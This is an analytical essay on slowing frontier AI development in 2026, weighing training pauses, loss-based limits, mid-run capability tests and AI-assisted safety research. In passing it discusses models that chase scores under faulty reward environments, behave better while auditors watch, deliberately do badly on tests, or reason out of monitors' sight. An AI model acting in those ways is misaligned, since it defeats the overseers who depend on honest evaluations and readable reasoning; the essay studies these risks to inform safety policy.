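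Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

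### How six weeks shrink to two or three days

If Anthropic pauses pretraining for six weeks, a dangerous capability that first appears several models later is postponed by only two to three days, mainly because research continues during the pause. If efficiency improves 6x a year, six weeks of research makes training about 1.23x more efficient, so a run that starts in January can produce a better model than one that starts in November. Anthropic loses mainly the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. The short delay is consistent with all progress running about 5% to 7% slower for six weeks.

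The 14-day wait does more, although it is shorter, because it applies to every new frontier model. Each generation starts helping with research two weeks later, which delays the next generation as well. Lifland estimates the effect of keeping to such a rule for as long as AI research is accelerating:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
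|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei proposes a rule that would legally require the longer wait for significantly more capable models. Lifland's estimate for this wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

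The calendar delay also measures something different from the modelled delay. It is the six extra weeks Anthropic has to secure one particular model before training it, whether or not later models slip. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A company can do more safety work in the same months this way, without moving any dates.

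A longer ban on training runs would create an overhang if research were allowed to continue. If efficiency improved 6x and available compute grew 4.1x during a one-year ban, a developer's first new run could have about 25 times the effective compute of its last. The ban would turn a steady trend into a jump, as OpenAI's pretraining troubles may have done by accident.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research instead. Companies would log what every chip was doing and keep capabilities work below an agreed share of their compute. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and customers get 51%. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute by a factor of 3.3 with the same researchers would slow research to about 58% of its former speed. The effect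 is much larger than that of Anthropic's delay, but the cut would cost the company far more.

People still disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. He wants companies to stop capabilities research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown that lasts many years. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, none of the measures that companies took in 2026 provides nearly enough time.

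### Common limits based on loss

Pachocki proposed common limits that would each hold until the field reached a concrete milestone in understanding or monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that OpenAI staff quickly described the proposal as a starting point rather than a specific plan.

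A loss threshold captures efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, because a method that achieves lower loss with the same number of FLOP moves the model closer to the loss threshold. Loss also keeps falling after benchmark scores have reached their maximum, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

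Kaplan agrees that companies need shared measures but has three objections to a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't capture the capability gained from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to its release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for differences in tokenizers. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds at the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the original rate. Ivanov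 warns that it may not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining might push other methods harder.

Suppose OpenAI reached a loss of 0.70 in February 2027, as its fastest recent trend would imply, and a limit stopped it there. If a new monitoring system wasn't ready until May 2028, scores could still rise by eight or nine points in those 15 months, about the difference between o1 and GPT-5.

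The second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. A developer could skip the small final adjustments that lower the loss and make up for them during post-training. It could also train the model partly on another objective, or leave the test text in a format the model had rarely seen. None of this would hurt sales, because customers do not pay for low loss. A company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

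Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. He worries more about comparing loss between companies, because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces than OpenAI's. Even Claude 1, from 2023, would be far past a limit of 0.70 on the published figures. A common unit and a common test text would fix most of this problem.

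The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining could instead apply very intense reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if even one has a badly designed reward, intense training can make the model habitually chase scores. Some of the company's recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

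机器之心 reports that he supports this with audit results for four models that entered post-training around the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only while auditors were watching. And the table compares models by size rather than by how much reinforcement learning they received.

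One main reason for Pachocki's proposal is the danger that, as pretraining improves and loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. A capability index covers all of training, but developers can calculate it only once the model exists, so it gives a later warning than loss.

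### Testing a new method early in a training run

A developer can get some warning before a full training run by testing a new method at small scale. Under one proposal, a company with a better architecture, training procedure or dataset would first train a model with far less compute than its last run used, then stop and test both the loss and actual capabilities. If the small model did much better than older methods would at the same scale, the company would know that a full run might produce a jump. It would then continue in stages, test more often as the model approached the level of the best existing one, and stop automatically if scores rose abruptly.

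The first stage needs few resources, since a single H100 can complete a run of 10^19 FLOP in about seven hours. But one small test can badly understate a gain that depends on scale. If a new method had a 2x advantage at 10^19 FLOP that grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it would reach about 900x at 10^26 FLOP. Testers therefore need to run the method at several scales to see whether its advantage is growing.

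Tests set at each tenfold increase in compute come quickly at the start of the full run. In a run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days at a constant speed, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after one day and 10^26 after ten. The last tenfold increase takes the other 90 days. After a worrying result on day 10, the company would have up to three months to decide what to do, if it were willing to leave expensive chips idle or switch them to other work.

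Tests partway through a training run can miss dangerous abilities for several reasons. A model measured mid-run looks weaker than one trained to stop at that point, but testers can correct for this by finishing a copy early. They also need to give the copy some post-training, because a base model may show little of what reinforcement learning will bring out, as GPT-4o showed little of what o3 could do. Some abilities appear only late in training, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

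Early tests are best suited to a jump in pretraining, where the new method's advantage is already visible in a small model. They would help much less with a trend break caused by many small improvements that each look unremarkable. They also do little against a new method that needs little compute if the people who have it want to see how far it can go.

### When AI speeds up safety research

All these measures are meant to gain calendar time. If better AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, the fourth premise would fail and the measures would matter less.

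There is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

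The agents had a clear target and could measure whether each attempt brought them closer to it. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even the best model may have had little skill.

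Newer models have not clearly improved on this. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. The test is too small to show that models got worse, but models that had become much better at judging research should have scored well above 60%.

AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because companies can measure much of their capabilities work by loss or benchmark scores. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also concerned well-specified tasks. Safety could therefore fall further behind even if AI speeds up both.

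How far safety work falls behind depends on how much of it AI can take over. At Anthropic's faster pace, a dangerous capability would arrive in just under 14 months, before the 18-month monitoring project is finished. If AI does its share of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, AI must take over a little more than a quarter of the project for it to finish in time. If AI can take over half, the project needs about ten months. Even infinitely fast AI could not then bring it below nine months, because people would still need that long for the other half.

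This result is more favourable for AI-assisted safety work than one might expect from the TASTE scores alone. A project with a fixed design and a measurable goal could plausibly pass the one-quarter mark. An open problem, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's reasoning, might not, because most of the effort goes into deciding which approaches are worth trying.

### How long safety work has taken

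There is little public evidence on how long safety work takes, but the known cases range from weeks to most of a year. Anthropic allowed at least six weeks to improve the security and alignment of one model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at most about two months after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies were improving methods they already had, so neither case shows how long a new kind of safeguard would take.

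New tests can take months to prepare. By early March 2026, METR's tasks were already too short to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely, and METR reported results from much longer tasks in November. If time horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they grew more than sixfold in those eight months. AI could write some of the test software faster, but METR also needs to know how long each task takes a skilled human, and measuring that for a week-long task takes a week.

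Outside reviews also take time, even when a company cooperates. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic's best internal model in August 2026 scored 175.8 on the company's index. A September model scored 181.8, and by November, when outsiders could read METR's findings, Anthropic had a model that scored 186.3.
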